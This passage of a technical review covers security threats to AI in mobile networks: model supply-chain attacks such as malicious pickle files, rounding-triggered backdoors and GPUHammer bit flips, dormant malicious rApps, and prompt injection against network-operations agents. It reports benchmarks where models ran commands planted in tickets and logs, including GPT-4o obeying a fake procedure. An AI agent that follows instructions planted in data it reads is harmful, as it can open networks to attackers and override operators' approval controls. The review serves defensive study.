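The combined defence that withstood adaptive attacks in the previous section consists of robust aggregation and further training on clean data. The further training works on the finished model, so only robust aggregation requires access to individual updates. A server could run the aggregation inside a trusted execution environment to hide the updates from its operator, but the clients' privacy would then depend on that hardware.

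## Weaknesses in the software and hardware that deliver and run models

Besides exploiting what a model reads, learns or gives away, an attacker can target the files, programs and chips around it. The model in a power-saving rApp, for example, depends on other people's code libraries, a file format, an online registry and a supplier's update system before an operator installs it. A server program then loads the model file, and a processor runs it. An attacker who controls any of these can change the model's answers or use the model to get into the operator's other systems.

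*Towards a Zero-Trust Supply-Chain Assurance Rubric for O-RAN RIC Applications* (Chiu, 2026) divides the life of an xApp or rApp into six stages. The table summarizes the threats at each stage and the evidence that could expose them.

| Stage | What an attacker could do | Evidence that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Tamper with a library or take over the build server | A record of which machine built the package, and from which source code |
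| Signing | Steal the supplier's signing key | Logs of what the key signed |
| Registry | Put a different file behind a version label, or offer an old release as new | The file's digital fingerprint, registry logs |
| Installation | Bypass checks or grant excessive permissions | Records of approvals and permissions |
| Operation | Misuse permissions or reach other applications | Audit logs, network rules |
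| Update | Alter the new version or bring back a flawed old one | A signed list of versions, rollout logs |

Chiu proposes that operators grade applications from 0 to 3 on development practices, transparency about components, and proof of origin, and use the lowest grade as the overall grade. An rApp from a careful supplier that provides only a basic list of components would therefore get a 1. Chiu has not tested the scheme on real packages, so its cost and its rate of wrong decisions are unknown.

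### Libraries that other people maintain

Developers usually build models with frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, which install many smaller packages. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes how an attacker exploited PyTorch's use of one such package, torchtriton, in late 2022. PyTorch's developers kept torchtriton in their own index for test versions of the framework. The attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the main public index, which the standard installer preferred. Developers who installed a test version got the attacker's package, which sent out their usernames, network addresses and files.

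The O-RAN ALLIANCE requires suppliers to provide a signed list of components with every software delivery. A list of names alone would not have exposed the fake torchtriton package, which had the same name as the real one. The list would also need to give each package's source or fingerprint.

Smith and Ingram also report configuration errors in TensorFlow's build system that would have let an attacker take over build machines and publish malicious releases. Users would have had little reason to suspect such a release, since it would have come from the official source.

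A library can also weaken a model without running any obviously hostile code. In *One RNG to Rule Them All*, Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) examined how machine-learning frameworks produce random numbers and found insecure practices, including seeds based on a fixed text or the system clock. A seed is the starting value from which a program calculates its random numbers, so anyone who knows the seed and the method can calculate the same numbers.

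A predictable random seed can undermine differential privacy, which hides a client's data behind random noise. Suppose a client adds noise of 2.3 to a parameter update of 0.9, so the server receives 3.2. If the seed is the time in whole seconds, an attacker who knows the day has only 86,400 seeds to try. The attacker can generate the noise for each seed and subtract it from the update. With thousands of parameters, probably only the right seed would leave plausible values. Inspecting the noise would not reveal the flaw, because it would still look random.

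Prabhu and colleagues built a tool that finds insecure random functions in a library and replaces them while the program runs. In tests on PyTorch, the tool caused a moderate slowdown when it checked the source code in advance, and a significant one when it also tested the random numbers during the run.

### Why opening a model file can run a program

Developers often save trained PyTorch models in pickle, Python's general format for storing objects. A model consists mostly of numbers, which are harmless to read, but a pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object. An instruction can call a function with chosen arguments, so an attacker can include a call that starts another program.

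The loader follows the instructions in the model file in order, so the attacker's program can start before the model receives any input. The program has the same permissions as the software that opened the file. The file may also contain a model that works normally, in which case an accuracy test would not reveal the problem.

Keras, a library used with TensorFlow, has a similar weakness. Developers can add their own Python code to a network as a "Lambda layer", and loading the saved layer can execute code. Later versions of Keras have a safe mode that prevents this. However, Smith and Ingram explain that Keras still uses the older, vulnerable code for files from version 2.12 or earlier, so an attacker can exploit even an updated library by supplying a file in the old format.

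Attackers have used these weaknesses outside the laboratory. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The files exploited pickle. They were a small share of the site's models, but Smith and Ingram report that others using the same weakness were still appearing in early 2025. They attribute this partly to a shortage of alternative formats and partly to developers caring more about performance than security.

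Formats such as safetensors store only a model's weights and a description of how to arrange them, so the file contains no code for the loader to run. They do not protect against a backdoor in the weights. The poisoned xApp described earlier, which cut a user's throughput when two measurements took chosen values, would work just as well if its model were loaded from a safetensors file.

### A tested model can change before it reaches the device

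Engineers often test a model at full precision and then compress it for a small device by rounding its weights. Smith and Ingram cite studies in which attackers designed models to misbehave only after the weights are rounded.

As a simplified example, suppose a trigger sets two features to 1, and their weights are 0.51 and −0.49. In the full model, the trigger adds only 0.02 to the score. If compression rounds the weights to whole numbers, they become 1 and 0, and the trigger adds 1. Real compression rounds much less coarsely, but an attacker can spread the effect over a network's many weights.

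A supplier who tests only the full model would not find this backdoor, even with the right trigger. Testing the compressed version could reveal it, but only if the tester came across the trigger.

Attackers can also exploit updates by sending a device an old release with a known flaw. The old release still has a valid signature, because a signature shows only who released a file and that nobody has changed it since. If a camera accepts any version its manufacturer signed, an attacker who controls the download can therefore get it to install the flawed one. The camera can prevent this by storing a version number that can only increase and refusing anything older, though the manufacturer then needs another way to undo a faulty update.

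### Flaws in inference servers

An inference server is a program that loads models, accepts inputs over a network and returns the outputs. In August 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz disclosed a chain of flaws in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, which is unrelated to the torchtriton package. The attack needed no password:

1. The attacker sent a request that caused an error, and the error message revealed the name of a memory area that Triton used internally.
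2. Triton has a legitimate feature that lets customers share memory with the server to speed up large requests. It did not check whether the name a customer gave belonged to one of its own private areas, so the attacker could use the leaked name to read and change that memory.
3. By altering the data there, the attacker could take control of the server.

An attacker in that position could copy the models, read customers' inputs or change the answers without needing a surrogate model or a perturbation budget. NVIDIA released a fix, but until operators installed it, their main protection was keeping strangers from reaching the server, which is harder for a public cloud service than for a controller inside a mobile network.

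An attacker who makes a server stop responding sets off an alarm, but one who makes it mark a particular camera's traffic as harmless may go unnoticed. The wrong result looks like an ordinary model error, and an engineer who examined the model file would find it unchanged.

### One flipped bit in a graphics processor

An attacker may also be able to damage a model in memory without any access to the model. Memory chips store each bit as a small electrical charge, and repeatedly reading one row of cells in quick succession can disturb the charge in neighboring rows. This effect, known as Rowhammer, can change a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. In 2025, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated it on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics processor with an attack called GPUHammer, in which the attacker runs an ordinary program on the same processor as the victim's model.

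A single bit can be enough because of how computers store fractions. A 16-bit number has five bits for its exponent. Flipping the highest of these from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 65,536, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768 and overwhelms the other weights in its layer. In the experiments, one such flip reduced an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to less than 1%.

The stored model file stays the same, so its signature remains valid, and reloading it removes the fault. An engineer would probably suspect failing hardware. Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits, and NVIDIA advised customers to turn it on. On the A6000, error correction slowed machine-learning tasks by up to 10% and used about 6% of the memory.

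The attack could matter for AI-RAN, because some designs run radio processing and outside customers' AI programs on the same graphics processors. If a customer's program could corrupt a weight in a learned channel estimator, reception might fail across a whole cell, and the corrupted weight would stay in memory until the model was reloaded. Conventional radio software also keeps data in this memory, but a corrupted signal sample lasts only until the next one arrives.

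GPUHammer did not test this situation. It used the A6000, a workstation card, and found no flipped bits on the A100, a data-centre processor. An operator can also avoid the problem by giving outside customers separate processors.

### Third-party rApps as a way in

The O-RAN design encourages operators to buy rApps from many suppliers. Riggio (2026), in *Mapping the rApp Attack Surface*, distinguishes five sources of danger:

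- a supplier who deliberately sells a malicious rApp;
- an intruder in an honest supplier's build system;
- a harmless rApp with more access than it needs;
- an attacker who exploits the environment in which rApps run;
- an attacker who gets in through the operator's management tools.

The third is not malicious, but anyone who takes over that rApp gets its excess access. Monitoring will not reliably flag the rApp before a takeover, because everything it does is authorised.

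Riggio then describes four routes to harm, the first of which is the supply chain. In one scenario, an intruder adds code to an rApp. The code stays inactive during testing and starts only some time after installation, under particular traffic conditions.

Once active, the code uses the second route, policy manipulation. The rApp starts sending policies that slightly favour ordinary subscribers over business customers. In the open-source reference platform, the software that accepts policies checks only that required fields are present and values are within the permitted range. A policy that cuts a guaranteed download rate by 25% can pass this check, and the xApps then carry it out. Over several weeks, business customers get slower service at busy times, and the operator attributes this to growing demand.

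The third route is data theft. In the second scenario, an energy-saving rApp has permission to read nationwide records of phones moving between cells. An attacker breaks into it six months after installation. The platform already sends the rApp new data every minute, so the attacker only has to forward a copy, without making any unusual requests. The attacker then combines the records with commercial location data to work out where selected people have been.

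The fourth is lateral movement, which means using one compromised program to reach others. Operators run rApps in containers, which are meant to keep programs apart on a shared computer. Kubernetes, the software that commonly manages containers, gives each one a credential by default. If several rApps share an area and no rule blocks traffic between them, an attacker who has compromised one can use its credential to find the others and contact them directly.

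Neither scenario describes a real incident. Riggio found known software flaws that match the first and fourth routes, mostly in general tools such as Kubernetes, but found no rApp-specific flaws for policy manipulation or data removal. Riggio attributes this to the non-real-time RIC having been studied less than the near-real-time one. That is plausible, but it also means the likelihood of these attacks is unknown.

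Riggio cites an earlier report on Open RAN security that rates the threat from rApps as medium, on the grounds that rApps mainly optimise the network and a compromised one would only degrade service. Riggio considers this rating too low because the controller learns from the results of its own policies. A model that retrains on measurements from a badly run network may keep making poor decisions after the malicious rApp is gone.

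### The specification does require signed packages

Riggio also writes that O-RAN specifications do not make suppliers sign rApp packages. Gajjar and colleagues, by contrast, cite requirements for signed packages and certificates. The specification itself settles the question. ETSI's *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (2025), which the European standards body published a year before Riggio's article, applies the same packaging rules to xApps and rApps. All the main steps carry the word "shall", which makes them mandatory:

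1. The supplier signs the package before delivery.
2. The operator's management platform checks the signature when the package arrives.
3. The operator adds its own signature before putting the package in its catalogue.
4. The platform checks both signatures when it starts the application.

According to the O-RAN ALLIANCE's summary of its February 2026 rules, suppliers must still sign packages and the management platform must still check them, so Riggio is wrong on this point. Gajjar and colleagues are right that packages must be signed, although in ETSI's version, the control they cite for this requirement concerns authenticated connections.

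The 2025 text is weaker on downgrades, saying only that applications "should" be protected from a return to older, vulnerable versions. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026) reports that version 15 of the specification strengthens the rules on unauthorised installation and on failed updates and rollbacks.

A written requirement also does not show what operators have installed. The O-RAN ALLIANCE has introduced a security certificate that independent laboratories can award, but so far it covers only the radio unit, not the controllers or their applications. An operator therefore has to test whether a controller rejects an unsigned rApp or take the supplier's word for it.

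Signing prevents tampering between the supplier and the operator, and it leaves evidence of who supplied a harmful package. But even a perfect signature check would stop few of Riggio's five dangers. A malicious supplier can sign its own rApp. If an intruder has altered the code in the build system, the honest supplier signs the altered version. A signature check also doesn't address excess permissions, weak containers or stolen administrator accounts.

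The supplier's signature does not cover a model that the operator later retrains on its own data, because retraining creates a new file. The O-RAN ALLIANCE lists model integrity as a separate requirement, and an operator could meet it by signing each retrained model before use.

The specification also requires the supplier to certify the package and the operator to test it for known vulnerabilities. For certification, ETSI suggests vulnerability scans and penetration tests. New malicious code that stays dormant for months would probably pass, since it matches no known flaw.

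### Who may read and write what

The damage an installed application can do depends on its permissions. Overly broad permissions let it falsify other applications' measurements. Under ETSI's guideline, an xApp should have only the permissions its work requires, but the operator has to decide what those are.

Riggio recommends giving every running rApp its own identity and checking each request against a detailed list of permitted data. The power-saving rApp in the earlier experiments needs the load on each cell but not the records of phones moving between cells. Riggio estimates that each check adds 2 to 10 milliseconds, which is negligible for an rApp but could use up all the time available to the fastest xApps.

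Permissions cannot stop an rApp from misusing access it needs. An optimiser must be able to send policies, so the operator has to detect misuse by looking for changes in the policies themselves. In Riggio's tests, detecting moderate manipulation took a window of at least 200 policies. An rApp that sends one policy per second produces that many in 3.3 minutes, but one that decides every 15 minutes, like the power-saving rApp, would need 50 hours. Manipulation below the alarm threshold stayed undetected however long the window was.

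This kind of monitoring also needs a record of normal behaviour. Riggio proposes making one during a trial period after installation, but malicious code could behave normally until the trial ends. The operator might then detect it only once its behaviour changes.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

The malicious files on Hugging Face and the fake torchtriton package show that attackers target the software around models. In 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers had spent months breaking into servers that ran Ray, a tool for spreading AI work over many machines. Ray accepted jobs without checking who sent them, because its developers expected customers to keep it on a private network. Although the servers ran valuable models, much of what the attackers wanted was computing power, which they used to mine cryptocurrency. They also stole passwords.

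MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes the torchtriton and Ray cases. It also includes cases in which criminals manipulated a model's input directly. In one, two people in China defeated a tax service's facial recognition by replacing a phone's camera feed with animated photographs of other people. They then issued false invoices worth about 77 million dollars. This was an evasion attack on a system in everyday use, and it did not require them to calculate a perturbation.

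None of these cases involved a mobile network. The telecom breaches that Gajjar and colleagues discuss resulted from more familiar weaknesses:

- At SK Telecom in South Korea, malware led to the leak of 26.96 million user records. The company had not adequately protected its SIM data.
- At NTT Com in Japan, intruders reached information on nearly 18,000 organisations. Gajjar and colleagues suggest stolen passwords, unpatched systems or configuration errors as possible causes.
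- At Virgin Media O2 in Britain, a configuration error in the 4G network exposed the locations and types of customers' devices.

Gajjar and colleagues also cite a British cybersecurity official who said in 2025 that basic flaws such as default passwords cause a large proportion of telecom breaches. Outsiders have repeatedly got into operators' systems, which makes the access that many attack papers assume more believable. These cases do not show that an intruder could reach a RIC's database, which may be on a separate and better protected network.

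The lack of attacks on models in this list is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Operators have only recently begun to let learned components control live networks, so there has been little to attack. Data theft may also come to light when stolen records turn up for sale, but if an attack makes a cell switch off at the wrong time, the operator may blame a poor forecast and never report an attack.

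### Whether real attackers need gradients

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese and co-authors argued that research on attacking models had drifted away from what attackers do. Criminals want results with the least effort, and calculated perturbations take work to prepare and deliver. They examined phishing pages that had caused trouble for a commercial detector and found simple tricks, such as altered company logos.

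Smith and Ingram consider conventional attacks on the software around a model often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model itself, and they expect intruders to pursue the same goals. An intruder can slow a model down, flood analysts with false alarms or change the model's weights directly. For example, an attacker who uses the Triton flaws to take control of the server can choose its answers.

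Several attacks in earlier sections fit this view, since attackers can pad messages, delay packets and replay old records without computing gradients. These attacks still exploit weaknesses in models, so the argument is a reason to study simpler attacks on models rather than to dismiss the risk.

Smith and Ingram's comparison applies only when the attacker already has access to the system. Many attackers, such as the owner of a phone or a jammer, do not. They may find it harder to break into the server than to mislead the model, and fixing every flaw in the server would not stop them from misleading it.

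Preparing calculated attacks in advance also makes them easier to carry out. If many operators bought the same xApp, an attacker might be able to reuse one universal perturbation against all of them, though Gajjar and colleagues did not test this.

An operator's priorities should therefore depend on what access an attacker could have. Safe file formats, timely updates and narrow permissions address the methods that intruders and dishonest suppliers have already used. To defend against attackers who can only send signals or traffic, the operator has to test the model itself, and the tests should include both crude and calculated changes to its input.

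## Language-model agents that operate networks

The power-saving rApp described earlier reads cell loads and chooses one of six actions, but it cannot read an engineer's note that a cell has a faulty radio. A *language model*, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, can read such notes. An *agent* is software that connects a language model to tools, such as a log search or a command that changes a base station's settings. The model reads a task, calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step.

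Ngo, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Net Analyzer rApp for Explainable and Safe Automation in O-RAN*, tried such an agent on a 5G testbed with two indoor cells. They deliberately misconfigured the cells so that devices switched between them too readily, then walked a robot dog with a 5G camera across the boundary. The agent worked in five steps:

1. It received a batch of network events and identified the repeated switching as abnormal.
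2. It searched the logs and found that signal differences of less than 1 dB were triggering the switches.
3. It read the cells' settings and judged them too sensitive.
4. It recommended raising two signal margins from 2 to 4 dB and the waiting time before a switch from 100 to 320 milliseconds.
5. An engineer approved the new values, and separate software applied them.

Agents can also start from an *intent*, an operator's statement of the result they want, such as priority for a hospital's video calls. The agent turns it into settings or a formal request that other software can process. *Intent-Driven 6G Service Orchestration* (2026) tested this with six GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 models over 930 runs. It worked for 97% of structured requests and 90% of those in natural language, and the system rejected every request the network could not fulfil. Mayhoub and colleagues describe a prototype in which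 language models only write and check a contract, and ordinary rApps and xApps carry it out.

### Deployed assistants and laboratory prototypes

Most deployed agents help engineers find faults. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the source for the first three rows of the table. The next two rows come from *O2 Telefónica develops AI assistant for network operations* (RCR Wireless, 2026) and *AI agents for mobile network* (Deutsche Telekom, 2025). The last row comes from *MobiLLM* (Wen, Sharma and colleagues, 2025).

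| Agent | Status | Task | What happens before a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetAssistant | In production in data centres | Runs diagnostic checks in answer to engineers' questions | Engineers decide |
| BiAn | In production at Alibaba Cloud | Ranks the devices most likely to have failed | Engineers decide |
| Confucius | Two years in production, over 60 applications | Builds workflows from existing procedures | Software verifies the workflow |
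| Network Operations Agent | O2 Telefónica in Germany began deployment in 2026 | Suggests diagnostic steps and solutions | Engineers decide |
| RAN Guardian Agent | Live at Deutsche Telekom since 2025 | Prepares the radio network for public events | The agent can act autonomously |
| MobiLLM | Prototype | Plans responses to attacks on the radio network | An engineer approves |

Deutsche Telekom's agent does the most. One part searches websites and social media for upcoming events, another checks whether nearby antennas can handle the crowd, and a third can reallocate capacity or adjust settings.

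A TeckNexus study of 50 operators, reported in Corriere Comunicazioni's *Ai, gli agenti nelle reti, ecco le telco pioniere*, found that at 54% of the operators, people still carry out the agents' recommendations. At 42%, agents complete routine tasks alone. These figures also cover customer service, where agents are most common, so they are not specific to network operations. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a research review by Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), found comparatively strong evidence for agents that retrieve information or diagnose faults, but much less for those that change settings.

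### Data and instructions arrive as the same text

A language model receives its instructions as text, and the tickets and logs it works on are also text. In *prompt injection*, an attacker plants text in this material that the model treats as an instruction. This can give the agent a new task, whereas a false measurement can only push the power-saving rApp towards the wrong choice among its six actions. The attacker only needs to put a plausible sentence where the agent will read it, and doesn't need gradients or a surrogate model.

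Outsiders can often put text in the logs and reports that these agents read. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) points out that when a user's input causes an error in a cloud application, the application often logs an error message containing that input. For mobile networks, *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (Gajjar and Shah, 2026) suggests that an attacker could hide an instruction in a phone's crash report.

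Someone could also mislead Deutsche Telekom's agent with false information, without giving it any instruction. For example, they could invent a festival on social media so that the agent directs capacity to an empty field. The company says the agent automatically verifies what it finds.

The harm also depends on how many tools the agent has. *Towards Resilient and Autonomous Networks* (2026) says that a compromised 5G model affects one task, whereas a proposed 6G model would take instructions from operators and business customers across the whole network. It also warns that conventional input checks have difficulty detecting injected instructions. A range check can reject an impossible signal strength, but a malicious sentence may look like an engineer's note.

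### A false approval in a ticket

Suppose a branch office is losing packets and an operator asks an agent to investigate:

1. The agent opens the ticket, which contains genuine measurements from the office's switch.
2. Below them, an attacker has added a comment. It claims that the network manager has approved a patch to the switch and that the agent should apply it immediately because of an emergency. The patch would remove a rule that blocks outside traffic.
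3. The agent accepts the claim and proposes a configuration change, naming the switch and the patch.
4. If nothing checks the proposal, the tool applies the patch and the switch starts admitting the attacker's traffic.

A safer system checks the company's change-management records between steps 3 and 4. It finds no approval for this patch, so it blocks the change and fetches the switch's logs instead. An attacker who can comment on a ticket can claim that a change has approval but cannot create the official record, so the check does not depend on recognising the comment as malicious.

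### NetInjectBench

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks of this kind in 130 invented scenarios. Of these, 40 were ordinary tasks, 40 contained an obvious malicious instruction, and 40 contained a disguised one, such as a false approval or a fake update to a procedure. The other 10 were legitimate configuration changes with valid approval records.

The agents could choose from six simulated tools. Four were low-risk tools for reading measurements, fetching logs, searching procedures and opening a ticket. The other two were for viewing the network's internal layout and changing its configuration. The researchers ran the 80 attack scenarios on three small open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which gave 240 attack instances. They counted an action as unsafe if, for example, the agent changed a configuration without approval or exposed the network's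 layout.

| Defence | Unsafe actions, obvious attacks | Unsafe actions, disguised attacks | Unsafe actions, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% | 82.5% |
| Safety instructions | 13.5% | 37.8% | 25.6% |
| Safety instructions, with a reminder after the ticket or log | 10.8% | 32.5% | 21.7% |
| Markers around untrusted text | 8.3% | 28.3% | 18.3% |
| Second call to the same model, as a judge | 5.0% | 15.0% | 10.0% |
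| Fixed block on configuration changes | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Check against approval records | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The defenses in the second to fourth rows use the prompt, the text given to the model, to warn the model about the ticket or log. How well they work depends on the model. With markers around the untrusted text, Llama3.1-8B still took an unsafe action in 1.25% of attacks, and Qwen2.5-7B did so in 48.75%. An operator who tested the markers on one model and later switched to another could lose most of the protection.

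The judge receives the task and the proposed action but not the ticket or log, so the attacker's text cannot influence it directly. But it does not receive the approval records either, so it cannot reliably tell approved changes from unapproved ones. The researchers did not test the judge on legitimate changes, so its 10% result does not show how many of those it would block.

The fixed block stopped all 30 attempts at legitimate changes (10 scenarios on each of three models), which would make the agent useless for that work. It also missed 12 attacks meant to obtain the network's layout, because it covered only the configuration tool.

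The check against approval records requires an approved status, an open maintenance window and a change number, and the tool, device and patch must all match the record. It allowed all 30 legitimate changes and, in a separate test, blocked all 90 versions with one or two of these details altered. It also restricted access to the network's layout.

The zero in the last row is partly due to the design, because the check blocks any configuration change without a matching record and none of the attacks had one. The test shows that the program enforces its rule, not that the agent recognises attacks better. With 240 instances, the researchers' 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends to 1.58%. The agent's final action was useful in 99% of attack instances, but fetching logs, which the system does first after blocking a change, often counted as useful.

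The check also works only if the records are correct. An attacker who can edit them, or persuade a manager to approve a harmful patch, can bypass the check. When an agent devises its own repair, no approval for that exact patch exists yet. Someone has to create one, which removes much of the time that automation saves.

Every scenario ended after one tool call, whereas in real work an agent might safely fetch a log and then find a malicious instruction inside it. The invented tickets may also differ from real ones, and the three models are old and small.

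### Stronger models reading cloud logs

In April 2026, Shah tested eight larger models as assistants that investigate faults in a cloud service and can run commands. The 32 attacks hid commands in material such as logs and error reports, often disguising them as the recommended repair. Shah ran each attack five times on each model, for 160 runs per model, and intercepted the commands before they could do harm. Shah also used ten harmless records as a comparison.

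The table shows how often each model tried to run the planted command exactly as written, and how often it tried to run any command that Shah's software classed as dangerous.

| Model | Planted command, fixes allowed | Planted command, told not to make fixes | Any dangerous command, fixes allowed | Any dangerous command, harmless records, fixes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 44% |
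| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Some stronger models resisted the planted commands much better, but the first column alone makes them look safer than they were. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but it ran other dangerous commands in 19.4% of attacks. It ran none when the records were harmless, so the attacks evidently influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often without an attack as with one, so the planted text may not have caused many of its errors.

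Recognising an attack did not always stop a model from acting on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed a suspicious web address in one planted command, removed the address and tried to run the rest. This would have changed a setting on a production system if Shah had not intercepted it. GPT-4o resisted a command labelled as a system override in all five runs, but followed one that cited a made-up company procedure every time.

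Commercial prompt-injection filters also performed poorly. Microsoft's detected one of the 32 attacks and Google's none, while Amazon's did not inspect text returned by tools. All the filters Shah tested recognised the same commands outside the logs, so the surrounding timestamps and error codes had disguised them. Cleaning the data may work better. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which misleading monitoring data led agents to compromise their own computer clusters. Cleaning that took account of the data's structure blocked the attacks without reducing normal performance.

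Seven of the eight models ran almost none of the planted commands when told not to make fixes, but Llama still ran 30% of them. An operator who wants an agent only to investigate can instead leave out the tools that make changes, so that the agent cannot make them even if it ignores its instructions.

These results are for cloud services, not mobile networks. Shah's agents could run almost any command, while a well-designed network agent would have a shorter list of tools. The software also identified dangerous commands by matching text patterns, a method that Shah had not validated.

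### Malicious intents sent with a stolen key

An attacker can also submit an intent directly instead of hiding an instruction in something the agent reads. *Intent injection attacks are a new worry for AI-native 6G networks* (Markovic, 2026) reports on a study of this attack by researchers at the University of Ottawa and Nokia Bell Labs. The attacker has a compromised key to the interface that accepts intents and hides malicious requests among routine ones. The attack does not depend on the system misinterpreting a request, because the malicious requests appear to come from an authorized user.

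The researchers built 1,100 intents, partly with help from a language model. For the malicious ones, they wrote 20 attacks and nine variants of each. One variant still discards traffic but limits logging, which leaves less evidence. A filter based on 88 suspicious terms caught only about 10% of the malicious intents.

Two new detectors analyze sequences of up to six requests, on the theory that an attacker's timing can reveal the attack. An earlier detector judged each request separately. The researchers tested all three on malicious intents that arrived at a steady average rate, at random, increasingly fast, or increasingly slowly.

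| Detector | Malicious cases caught |
|---|---|
| Reads runs, trained on safe and malicious examples | 75% to 96%, depending on the timing |
| Reads runs, trained only on normal activity | Most of any method in three timing patterns, about two-thirds at a steady pace |
| Reads single requests | Roughly 50% to 60% |

Part of the difference may come from how success is measured. A detector that reads whole runs succeeds if it flags a run containing any malicious request. A single-request detector that catches 55% of malicious requests has about an 80% chance of catching at least one in a run that contains two (1 − 0.45²), assuming the two results are independent.

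The labels may also have reduced the single-request detector's performance. To imitate ambiguous cases, the researchers relabelled 40 malicious intents as harmless and 90 harmless ones as malicious. If the 20 attacks and their variants were the only malicious examples, 90 of the 250 intents labelled malicious after this change had harmless content. A detector that reads only content would have little chance of identifying those 90.

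An attacker can also choose the timing, and the detector trained on normal activity did worst against a steady pace, which is easy to produce. A person has to review every run that either detector flags, so the detectors' practical value also depends on how many false alarms they raise.

*Enhancing Secure Intent-Based Networking with an Agentic AI* (2026), from the EU project MARE, recommends strong authentication and tracing every intent to a verified identity. An attacker with a stolen key can pass authentication that relies on the key alone, but tracing can still show whose key was used. *A Secured Intent-Based Networking (sIBN) with Data-Driven Time-Aware Intrusion Detection* (2025) notes that existing systems can check whether an intent is correctly written but not whether someone has tampered with it. It proposes a detector that assesses intents before they take effect.

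### Whether agents should control the network

Gajjar and Shah argue that agents should replace narrow models as the *orchestrator*, the part of the system that decides what the other parts do. Narrow models can work against each other, for example when an rApp is set to save energy and an xApp to maximise data rates. They also fail in unfamiliar conditions and cannot read a fault report or a business goal. In Gajjar and Shah's design, the narrow models remain as tools, and the agent decides when to use them and sets their limits.

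The proposed design addresses the objection that language models are too slow by assigning work according to the time available. A large model would set policy on the non-real-time RIC, a small one would direct the narrow models on the near-real-time RIC, and the narrow models would still make the millisecond decisions. Software would check each proposal against formal rules and test it in a simulated network to catch invented or faulty output. The models would run on the operator's own computers to keep its data private.

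Gajjar and Shah say prompt injection may be the most serious barrier to using agents in critical infrastructure. They conclude that their design would remain too vulnerable for real networks without provable limits on what an agent can do.

Zhang and colleagues, in a paper led by Nokia Bell Labs, argue that an agent may gather evidence and draft a change, but people or an established approval process should decide whether it goes ahead, and existing controllers should carry it out. They find that the evidence does not yet justify giving agents direct end-to-end control of a network. Bose and Adyapak (2026), in *A Survey of Security, Privacy, and Ethics of Large Language Models*, likewise recommend validating every action before an agent calls a tool.

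Agents also make errors when no attacker is manipulating them, which supports this caution. In ten test cases run five times each, MobiLLM included the right description of an attack among its top three choices 94% of the time, but called the right tool to respond only 64% of the time. In one case, it proposed turning on a protection that starts only after the attack has happened. Limiting MobiLLM to functions written by people did not prevent it from choosing the wrong one.

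Claims about speed also have little supporting evidence. *SoK: Semantic Decision Engines in Network Control Loops* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 139 bodies of work on systems that interpret requests and make network decisions. Fifty contain claims that a system fits a control loop or time limit, but only four of those include measurements that match the claim. In one of the review's own tests, every decision met a 10-second limit when requests arrived one at a time. At about five requests per second, a queue formed and every decision missed the limit.

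Gajjar and Shah also treat an agent's output as a proposal, so the two positions differ mainly on whether software or a person should have the final say. Software can check thousands of proposals against written rules, but a harmful change may break none of those rules, as with the malicious rApp's policy in the previous section. A person can ask why anyone wants the change, but not in a one-second control loop or for thousands of changes a day.

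Bilal and colleagues propose that each increase in an agent's authority should require stronger evidence, independent checks and a way to undo changes. An operator could then let an agent read logs freely but require approval for new settings and put firm limits on the few changes it may make alone.

Human approval may also fail to stop prompt injection. If an attacker's comment falsely states that a manager has approved a patch, the agent may repeat the claim in its summary to the engineer. NetInjectBench did not include human approvers, so it does not measure how often they would notice the false claim. An engineer would be more likely to notice it if they could see the original ticket and the official approval record.

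## Protecting models and limiting the harm a misled model can do

An operator can make a model harder to mislead, or arrange the network so that a misled model does little damage. For example, an rApp that misclassifies a busy cell as empty does no harm if another program keeps that cell switched on.

Two ways of protecting models, adversarial training and robust aggregation in federated learning, are applied during training. Randomised smoothing, anomaly detection and ensembles are mostly applied later, when the model is in use.

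### Randomised smoothing

Unlike most defences, randomised smoothing comes with a limited proof of robustness. The defender adds random noise to each of many copies of an input, classifies the copies and takes the most common label. A small change by an attacker shifts every copy slightly, so it can alter only some of the labels.

Suppose the noise in each feature has standard deviation σ, and the winning label receives a share p of the votes, where p is more than half. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that no change of length R or less can then alter the result:

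R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It equals 0 at p = 0.5 and 1.28 at p = 0.9, so with σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.32. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each feature, not the largest change to any one feature. An attacker who changes 14 features by 0.05 each makes a change of length 0.05 × √14 = 0.19, which this guarantee covers.

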